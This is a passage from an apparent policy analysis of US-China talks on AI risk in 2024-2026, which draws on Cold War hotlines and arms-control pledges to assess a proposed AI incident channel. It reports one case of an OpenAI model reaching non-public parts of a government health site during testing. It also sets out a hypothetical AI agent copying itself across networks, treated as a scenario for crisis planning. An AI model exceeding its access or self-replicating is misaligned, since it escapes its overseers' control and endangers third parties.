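Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" can counter the commercial pressure to build AI quickly, but some IDAIS signatories work for the companies under that pressure. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, as did senior figures from Zhipu in Venice and the Chinese start-up StepFun in Shanghai. These signatories have trade secrets to keep and may prefer rules that hurt a competitor more than their own employer. Even American companies find it hard to examine each other's work. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

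Company scientists know the newest systems best, and they can change what a company does without first persuading a president. They have conflicting loyalties, but so did Artsimovich and Velikhov, who worked with American scientists while employed by the rival Soviet state. These are good reasons to include company scientists in discussions of findings that outsiders can repeat, but not to take their word about a model that nobody else can test.

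Chinese participants may be unable to speak freely, a limit that Soviet participants also faced at the Dartmouth Conference. Witherspoon and colleagues note that the Soviet Union had no real concept of taking part as a private citizen. The organisers limited party-line speeches to the first hour of full sessions, and for seven years from 1977 the Soviet leadership refused to let one task force meet without direct supervision. The conference was still useful, partly because its Soviet members were close to the government and could report back to it.

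It is hard to find a scientist who has access to a government's leaders and is also independent of them. The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov could reach Gorbachev because he was an insider. Lack of independence is a serious problem when a Chinese participant describes what Beijing intends, but it matters little when American and Chinese scientists run the same test and get the same result.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese worry about AI is not just a message for foreigners. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning, a Chinese engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not signed any of the IDAIS statements, but he was speaking at an international conference, so his audience included foreigners.

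A more serious problem is that AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all, whereas physicists did not dispute that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. Many of the warnings also share signatories, so counting statements exaggerates how many experts agree. For example, Yao, Tse and the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, all IDAIS signatories, also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*.

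Larger groups have found some common ground. More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. More than 100 people from 11 countries shaped a list of research priorities in Singapore in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The next edition of that list, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), includes ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. But people can agree that a risk needs study while disagreeing completely about its size. Tse argued in Seoul that such deep uncertainty calls for precaution. That is reasonable, but a government that fears falling behind can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to keep developing AI.

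Cold War scientists also disagreed among themselves. Edward Teller, a designer of the American hydrogen bomb, promoted missile defence, while von Hippel opposed it. The Soviet scientists who helped bring about the ABM Treaty had to convince their own leaders, but they did not need every physicist to agree with them.

Expert agreement can also be short-lived. In the summer of 1958 American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva at their governments' request and agreed on a network of stations to police a test ban. When formal negotiations opened that autumn, the Americans presented new evidence that the network might need to be larger. The Soviets doubted that a government would change its position on scientific grounds alone and suspected a political motive. Findings about AI go out of date much faster than findings about earthquakes, so this could easily happen again.

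The London signatories made a testable prediction. If poorly equipped groups are carrying out state-level cyberattacks by the spring of 2027, the US and Chinese governments will have the same evidence. Otherwise, officials in both will have a reason to discount the scientists' next warning.

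## Talks and pledges between the two governments

American and Chinese officials have held two known sessions on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and their presidents have discussed the subject at several summits. The two countries have signed no treaty on AI, and most of what they agreed appears only in readouts, the separate accounts that each government publishes after a meeting. Either government can easily disown a statement that only the other published, so the table sorts the main statements by who made them.

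| Meeting | Both governments | One government only |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI risks | US: China misuses AI. China: the US should lift its restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | US: the talks should keep AI models from non-state groups |
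| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | US: both will call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General support for human control of AI | US: humans must take part in major military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) gave no agenda or date for the talks, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team.

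The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Diplomats often use "candid" to mean that they disagreed. In their statements, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Neither government announced a date for a second round, and no second round took place.

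In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say that the Geneva meeting stalled and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. This would also address McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats to Geneva.

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that sentence. The two leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

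The statement on nuclear weapons was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. That September, at a summit in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI that included a passage on human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. Xi accepted the principle two months later, so contact between the governments at least coincided with a change in China's public position.

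The change probably required little of Xi, since there is no sign that China had planned to let a computer launch its missiles. It did not lead to further cooperation. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* attributes this to China's determination to narrow the American lead.

### The return to talks in 2026

Official talks on AI lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. A year later, some well-connected Chinese experts wanted them resumed. Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The following month Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who had signed the Beijing red lines, urged cooperation on catastrophic risk at the Munich Security Conference. According to the newsletter AI Safety China, the Communist Party's *People's Daily*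 described AI safety as a shared challenge just before Trump visited Beijing in May.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to announce that the May summit had revived the talks. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep non-state groups from getting powerful models (Malay Mail, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks on 19 May, but in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, speaks of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and does not mention non-state groups. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University expected a broader agenda than in 2024, including, for example, AI's effect on jobs for young people.

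In July, officials were planning to hold the first session before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In August, Chinese officials and think tanks met Americans in Beijing for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, among the American participants.

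The official session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which reports only that the teams discussed it. Four days later, according to Global Times, China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". It was not the first overall, because the Geneva talks came earlier.

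National security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva talks, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who is in charge of trade, ran the session in New York. China's state broadcaster CCTV named the two men as their countries' leads on AI within the trade talks. Both have easy access to their presidents and, unlike the officials in Geneva, can offer concessions on other subjects. But neither commands armed forces or tests AI models, and a tariff dispute could easily interrupt an AI dialogue that depends on trade negotiators. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

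At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He proposed more dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and joint efforts to prevent its misuse. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. But ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, around the time of the summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

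Each government then published a list of results. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is almost the same, except that China promised the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November and wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI".

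According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's list of the summit's results didn't use it. In November, Xinhua used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting what Trump said and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting what Xi said. Chinese documents therefore don't support the White House's account of an agreement. The name itself hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a good reason to look for Chinese confirmation of the White House's more important claims.

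### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Bessent described the new dialogue in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He warned that the two countries would still keep competing on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

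Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua reported that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. It also reported that Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation.

In Shenzhen, Trump nevertheless rejected global regulation of AI on the grounds that it could hamper innovation, Euronews reported. This is consistent with what he told Xi if by cooperation he means exchanging information while each country remains free to do as it likes. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods fits that definition, but the rules Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on releasing powerful systems do not.

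As of 5 December, there was no public report that the second session, promised for November, had taken place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the session as upcoming, as did Caixin a week later. Officials sometimes meet without announcing it. However, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, another product of this year's summits, which was held by video on 13 November. A completed AI session would probably have been announced too.

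The two governments could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. He Lifeng attended the presidents' meeting and Bessent travelled to China for it, so both leads on AI had a chance to talk. Alternatively, Beijing may have delayed the session because Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the summit, though no official has said so. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much. If nothing has happened by the spring, the dialogue will look like the one in Geneva, which also ended after one session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

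### What human involvement rules out

The most ambitious pledge so far comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. AsiaOne quotes him describing the same understanding in three ways. He said first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

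These descriptions differ widely in scope. Since about 1980, American warships have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly, and Chinese warships carry similar guns. If such a system used AI, it would break a rule about "any" military decision, but not a rule about launching major operations. The two narrower versions are more believable because neither navy is likely to have given up its last defence against missiles without saying so.

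Under the narrowest version of the pledge, a general could order an attack and then let software choose every target. The pledge would also allow an officer to approve targets that software had chosen. An officer who approves one target a minute may do little more than accept the software's recommendations. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", which the Lima statement uses. The pledge does clearly rule out an AI system starting a major attack that no person has decided on.

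Few people have proposed building such a system, and AI is more likely to start a war by giving a false warning. Human involvement helped in September 1983 only because Stanislav Petrov had reasons to doubt the satellites and enough time to act on them. A commander who has never seen the software make a mistake and has two minutes to decide would satisfy the pledge but might still start a war.

The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear retaliation. In the mid-1980s it began operating Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee a response even if an American strike killed the leadership. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, sensors checked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If both occurred, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners had considered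 a fully automatic version and rejected it.

Perimeter would have complied with a rule that humans must be involved, but those humans would have been junior officers cut off from their commanders, with a machine signaling that their country was under nuclear attack. The fully automatic version would have broken the rule, but Americans might not have found out. Perimeter became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it in public.

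China has not published any confirmation of the pledge Bessent described. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's general remark about keeping AI under human control. Xi had said much the same in Washington in September, two months before Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, so the Shenzhen remark is weak evidence for it. Chinese readouts are short, and Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua printed. But both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting, while only the US has announced this pledge. Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

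Even if China confirmed the pledge, neither country could easily check that the other was keeping it. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they can't show whether a person approved a launch. The same drone could attack with or without an officer's approval, depending on a setting in its software. A country might learn of a breach from a spy, a leaked manual or an enemy that responded faster than any human could, but it would probably have trouble proving the breach in public.

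A pledge that nobody can check can still hold if neither side wants to break it. Political leaders rarely want a machine to be able to start a war, so the Lima statement's ban on AI launching nuclear weapons should be fairly stable. Governments will be more tempted to let AI act without human approval in conventional fighting, where the side that waits for an officer's decision may lose its aircraft or ships to one that doesn't. The Shenzhen understanding covers these harder situations in vaguer language than the Lima statement.

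### Cold War declarations without verification

Washington and Moscow also made promises that neither could verify. The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War began in 1972 as a proposal by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Henry Kissinger, then Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought this would leave Western Europe exposed to the larger Soviet army, so he spent a year making it vaguer. In the final version, each country promised not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or anyone else in circumstances that could endanger peace, and to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if nuclear war seemed possible. Another article protected the right of self-defence and all existing obligations to allies.

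The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 tested the agreement. Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not join him in enforcing a ceasefire, he might have to consider acting alone. American officials ordered their nuclear alert that night without consulting Moscow, and replied in Nixon's name that Soviet action would violate Article II of the agreement.

The Soviet Union did not send troops. The American alert and Egypt's decision to stop asking for superpower forces explain this better than Article II does. But the agreement let the Americans present their demand as something Brezhnev had already accepted, which may have made it a little easier for him to back down. The episode also shows how each side can interpret a vague promise in its own favour, since Washington cited one article and neglected the one on consultation.

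In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority. Reagan had already used the sentence about nuclear war in speeches. Neither government scrapped a weapon because of it, and the Soviet arsenal was still growing the following year.

The rest of the 1985 statement had effects that are easier to trace. Reagan and Gorbachev told experts to study the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 1987 their governments agreed to set them up. The two leaders also endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms, which guided the START I negotiations, and agreed to visit each other's countries. The statement's best-known sentence may have helped by showing officials on both sides that their leaders wanted these projects to succeed. But Gorbachev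 already wanted arms control, so it is hard to tell how much difference the declaration itself made.

Later uses of the sentence suggest that it does little by itself to restrain governments. The leaders of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert to discourage Western interference. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated it again in Shenzhen in November 2026.

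The United States and China have made an unverifiable military promise before. In June 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed that their countries would stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other, but crews could retarget a missile within minutes. The promise improved relations a little but offered almost no protection in a crisis. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions could be more useful because it affects how armed forces design systems years in advance. An officer who opposes buying a fully autonomous weapon could cite the president's promise if the president had put it in writing.

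Past statements have tended to work better when they gave officials something to do next. To follow up on the Shenzhen understanding, officials could ask each country's military to explain which decisions it counts as major and what a human must do before one takes effect. Neither military would have to reveal a weapon's design. Their answers might differ widely, and it would be much better to learn that in a meeting than during a crisis over Taiwan.

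### Whether the talks are worth having

MacCarthy and Schonander defend the dialogue as a limited exchange of technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, with no negotiated text. They would leave out export controls, policy on open-weight models and access to American systems, the subjects most likely to turn a technical meeting into an argument, as happened in Geneva.

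Such talks require little of either government, and they can correct mistakes that make a race worse. For example, if each government overestimates how fast the other is moving, a session on testing could make both less anxious. Washington may also learn something about Chinese AI, as the former officials who spoke to Chow hoped. CBS News reported that analysts thought the working groups set up in September could help keep disputes from escalating.

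The drawback of MacCarthy and Schonander's approach is that it leaves out subjects China cares about a great deal. A Chinese sceptic named Chen told Asia Times that Washington would never compromise on access to technology or export controls. He thought it wanted the greatest political gain while giving up as little as possible, and rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. He also called Trump's approach to China a tactic for the midterm elections in early November and predicted that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious afterwards.

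His prediction was half right. The US government tightened its chip restrictions less than two weeks after the vote, but Trump still went to Shenzhen and called for cooperation on AI when he no longer had an election to win.

Talks could reduce the leverage that McGuire wants Washington to build first. A president who wants a friendly summit might delay new export controls to get one. The new chip restrictions came just before the November summit and did not prevent it, which is some evidence against this. But Washington might have acted earlier or gone further if it hadn't been preparing for a meeting.

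China could also use the AI dialogue as leverage by suspending it in a dispute over Taiwan, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024. The threat would be more effective the more Washington values the dialogue. Officials could reduce this problem by keeping the incident channel separate, so that it would stay open if a meeting were cancelled.

Talks can also delay action. In the early 1970s Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, pressed for large cuts in the number of American troops in Europe. The Nixon administration argued that the United States should not give up troops for nothing when it could negotiate cuts on both sides. Mansfield's cuts never happened, and the negotiations, which opened in Vienna in 1973, lasted more than fifteen years without a result. For much of that time, the two sides argued about how many soldiers the Soviet bloc had.

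The Vienna talks may have been useful in the end. When Gorbachev decided to reduce Soviet forces, diplomats who already knew the subject negotiated a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in about twenty months and signed it in November 1990. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on how quickly the danger grows. Tank armies changed little between 1973 and 1988, but AI systems will not stay the same for even two years.

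Opponents of AI rules in Washington could use the dialogue to argue that the United States should regulate its companies only if China does the same, much as the Nixon administration used the Vienna talks. The dialogue does not seem to have delayed any rules so far, because Trump opposes them whether or not China is talking, and cancelling it would not produce the missing safeguards. The risk would be more serious under a president or Congress that wanted to regulate AI. The best protection is to pass domestic rules without waiting for China.

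Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has yet combined technical skill in testing models with authority over national security. A US Treasury official may promise to share testing methods that another agency controls, and a Chinese negotiator may have no power over the armed forces. These gaps in authority would limit the talks even if both presidents were sincere.

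The September session in New York fits that diagnosis, since trade officials led it and AI was one item among many. For the next session, each government could bring someone who tests advanced models and someone who can speak for the military. If Bessent and He again discuss AI as a side topic in a tariff negotiation, they will have little chance of agreeing on what "involved" means.

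## Hotlines and warnings of AI incidents

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is the most practical result of their talks so far. Like other confidence-building measures, it was easier to agree on than a limit would be. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that it has no means of enforcement, and it could still be useless in a crisis.

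For a warning to help, both governments have to recognise that an incident deserves one. Someone needs the authority to send the warning, and someone at the other end has to answer and have a reason to believe it.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy in readable form. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a bicycle messenger and hoping he would ride straight to the telegraph office.

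The hotline that opened in August 1963 was a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes that text gave leaders time to read carefully before they replied. The machines scrambled messages with random tapes, so neither country had to reveal its secret codes to the other. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each side knew that somebody was at the other end.

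Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt. Kosygin, the Soviet premier, wrote to President Johnson that morning, and they exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian ship. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the *Liberty* to investigate, not to join the war, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. The Soviets could check the explanation against what the aircraft did next.

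Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria. Johnson sent the American fleet in the Mediterranean closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. A fast channel can therefore carry threats as easily as reassurance. Freeman and McFarland report that the two governments used the hotline dozens of times, and that US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. Weinberger was proposing an upgrade at the time, so he had a reason to praise it.

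### Agreements about when to call

Unlike the 1963 agreement, the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 listed the nuclear incidents that required a message. Each country promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Each country also promised to report interference with its missile-warning systems, and to give notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other.

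The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set up direct contact between the people most likely to cause an incident. Captains used shared signals, naval attachés exchanged reports of collisions, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. But the agreement did not settle where ships could sail. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that were crossing Black Sea waters the Soviet Union claimed.

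The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry, had staff on duty around the clock. They exchanged notices of missile launches and, later, the data that arms treaties required. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia sent more than 25,000 notices. Most were routine, but they gave the staff constant practice and made an unusual message easier to spot.

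A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after telling Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin reportedly opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear launch.

### American calls to China

The United States and China have plenty of channels. They set up a presidential phone link in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. They extended the defence link to video in 2015. The table shows what happened when American officials tried to reach Chinese ones, according to Freeman and McFarland.

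| Year | Event | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US bombs China's embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refuses Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
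| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | The top US general gets through and reassures his counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | The US defense secretary and top general can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refuses the US defense secretary's call |

The 2001 collision between Chinese and American military planes killed the Chinese pilot and forced the American plane to land on Hainan, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and the two militaries' meetings on safety at sea. The safety meetings were the closest equivalent the two countries had to the annual US-Soviet naval reviews. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military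 talks.

Crisis communication between the US and China has had one clear success, in 2020, when Chinese leaders thought a US attack might be imminent and wanted to hear that it wasn't. Unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about the leaders' fears. After the 2023 balloon incident, by contrast, China's defence ministry said Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

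China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* infers that Beijing answers hotline calls when it fears escalation and leaves them unanswered when it does not. If so, the unanswered calls are less alarming than they look. But the inference rests on a handful of cases, and an American commander in a crisis could not safely assume that an unanswered call means Beijing does not fear escalation.

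### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

Many Chinese officials and scholars think a hotline could encourage American ships and spy planes to take more risks near China's coast, because Washington could phone to smooth over any accident. In 2021, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said Washington should not ask for a hotline while building up its forces in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The Soviet Union had more to gain than China does from rules that applied to both sides, because it could send its own ships and planes close to American forces.

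A government can also benefit from refusing a call. Wang Xue of Nanjing University says China deliberately delays communication to show resolve and put pressure on the other side. The Washington Times (2020) reported fears among American officials that a new crisis line with China could become a tool for deception.

Some of the silence may be procedural instead. China Brief describes a presidential or ministerial call as a series of steps, each needing approval, with a 48-hour window for a response. China's defence minister at the time was not a member of the commission that commands the armed forces. The Quincy Institute's manual *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* adds that Chinese officials tend to delay bad news for fear of punishment. It advises Americans not to treat an early failure to respond as hostile.

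Which explanation is right matters for AI, because better equipment won't help if Chinese leaders want to stay silent, but a simpler procedure might help if their officials are waiting for permission. The risk researcher Christian Ruhl, whose work Freeman and McFarland discuss, proposes a text channel on which a junior official could confirm receipt without giving a formal reply. China's border hotlines with India, which connect local commanders directly and skip the 48-hour window, are some evidence that procedure matters. But those commanders also have a stronger motive to answer, because they face armed troops across a disputed border.

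The seatbelt objection is weaker for AI accidents, since reporting an accident doesn't make it easier to send a spy plane along China's coast. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan cites, China also warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation. Along with the AI channel, the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). This is encouraging, but China has often negotiated such arrangements to repair relations and then not used them in the next crisis.

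### What the AI channel still lacks

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the AI channel had opened. Each government's list of summit results mentions the channel in one sentence, and neither list defines "incident".

Most of the detail about the channel comes from Bessent, who proposed it to make the two leading AI powers more transparent to each other. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). According to EconoTimes, Bessent said in November that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary mentions none of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*),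 so Washington may resist detailed common rules for the channel.

It will be hard to decide which AI incidents are serious enough to require a warning. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the site had belonged to a Chinese ministry, it is unclear whether Washington should have alerted Beijing. A low threshold would produce many alerts and expose companies' mistakes to a rival, while a high one would delay the warning until the damage was serious. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement avoided this problem by covering only events that could lead to nuclear war. An AI channel could similarly start with incidents that the other government might mistake for an attack.

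It is also unclear who would staff the channel. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), trade officials arranged it, but China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for the subject. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a dedicated line to people with technical expertise, because existing channels lack sufficient speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Resilience matters more than it did for the 1963 US-Soviet hotline, since an AI incident could disrupt the networks that carry the warning.

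The governments also have not said whether the recipient of an alert must acknowledge it, refrain from retaliating or help with the investigation, or whether it has any duties at all. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline on which a government could say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, because a government often cannot honestly say more in the first hour.

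### A stray AI agent in both countries

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, begins copying itself across computers in the United States and China. It runs on a modified version of a Chinese company's open-weight model. Someone using a false name started it on rented servers in the United States, and nobody knows whether that person still controls it.

Companies would probably notice before governments did. An American cloud provider might find computing work that no customer had ordered, and a Chinese bank might find software that none of its staff had installed. Each could spend days working out what it had found and deciding whether to tell the authorities. The governments might then disagree about which of them should send the alert. As Bessent describes the arrangement, each government reports incidents involving its own models, but this incident involves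 a Chinese model, American servers and an unknown culprit.

Both governments would have reasons to say little. Washington's best evidence might come from spying on Chinese networks, and sharing it would reveal the spying. Beijing might not want to admit which banks or power companies the agent had entered until they were secure again. Either government might also suspect that its own intelligence services were responsible, and the officials who staff the channel might not be cleared to know, so they could unknowingly send a false denial.

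If an American warning about an AI agent came late, Chinese officials might find the agent inside a power company's network during a dispute over Taiwan and trace it to American servers. China's automated defences might strike back at those servers, and American systems might treat that as a new attack. An American warning sent then would look like an excuse. The Soviet government was similarly late to disclose the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 26 April 1986. It admitted the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

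A false warning could do harm too. If American analysts mistook ordinary criminal software for an escaped AI agent, China might disconnect hospitals or banks unnecessarily. It might also suspect that Washington had sent the warning to see how China would respond. After a few false alarms, officials might ignore a real warning.

A hypothetical example shows how much a message from Washington might change Beijing's mind. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the agent is an American attack and an 80% chance that it is an accident. They expect Washington to call it an accident 90% of the time if it is one, and 60% of the time if it is an attack. If Washington calls it an accident, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls only to about 14% (0.12 divided by 0.84).

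A message that explained how to stop the agent would be much more convincing, because an attacker would rarely send one. If Washington would send such a message after half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, receiving it would lower the chance that the incident was an attack to about 2% (0.01 divided by 0.41).

Silence becomes more suspicious once a channel exists. On the first set of numbers, Chinese officials expect no message after 10% of accidents and 40% of attacks, so hearing nothing would raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to 50%. If they knew that Americans often fail to notice such accidents, and expected silence after 70% of them, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to about 13%. If the two countries open a channel without agreeing on what it covers, a missed alert could therefore be more dangerous than it would be without a channel.

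The two governments could reduce this danger with drills. Each could send the other descriptions of invented incidents, and both could say which ones they would report, how soon and to whom. Like the hourly test messages on the Moscow line, the drills would check that the system worked before it was needed. They would also expose disagreements about the threshold for reporting without revealing a real weakness.

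## Sharing safety technology with a rival

Warnings help only after something has gone wrong, but a country can also try to prevent its rival's accidents by sharing better safeguards. The United States did this in the early 1960s for Soviet nuclear weapons aimed at American cities.

### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In December 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, toured NATO bases in Europe with members of Congress. He saw German fighter planes loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, built a lock to deal with the problem, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered it for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The first versions were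 little more than a switch with a short numerical code. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead and disable it after too many wrong codes.

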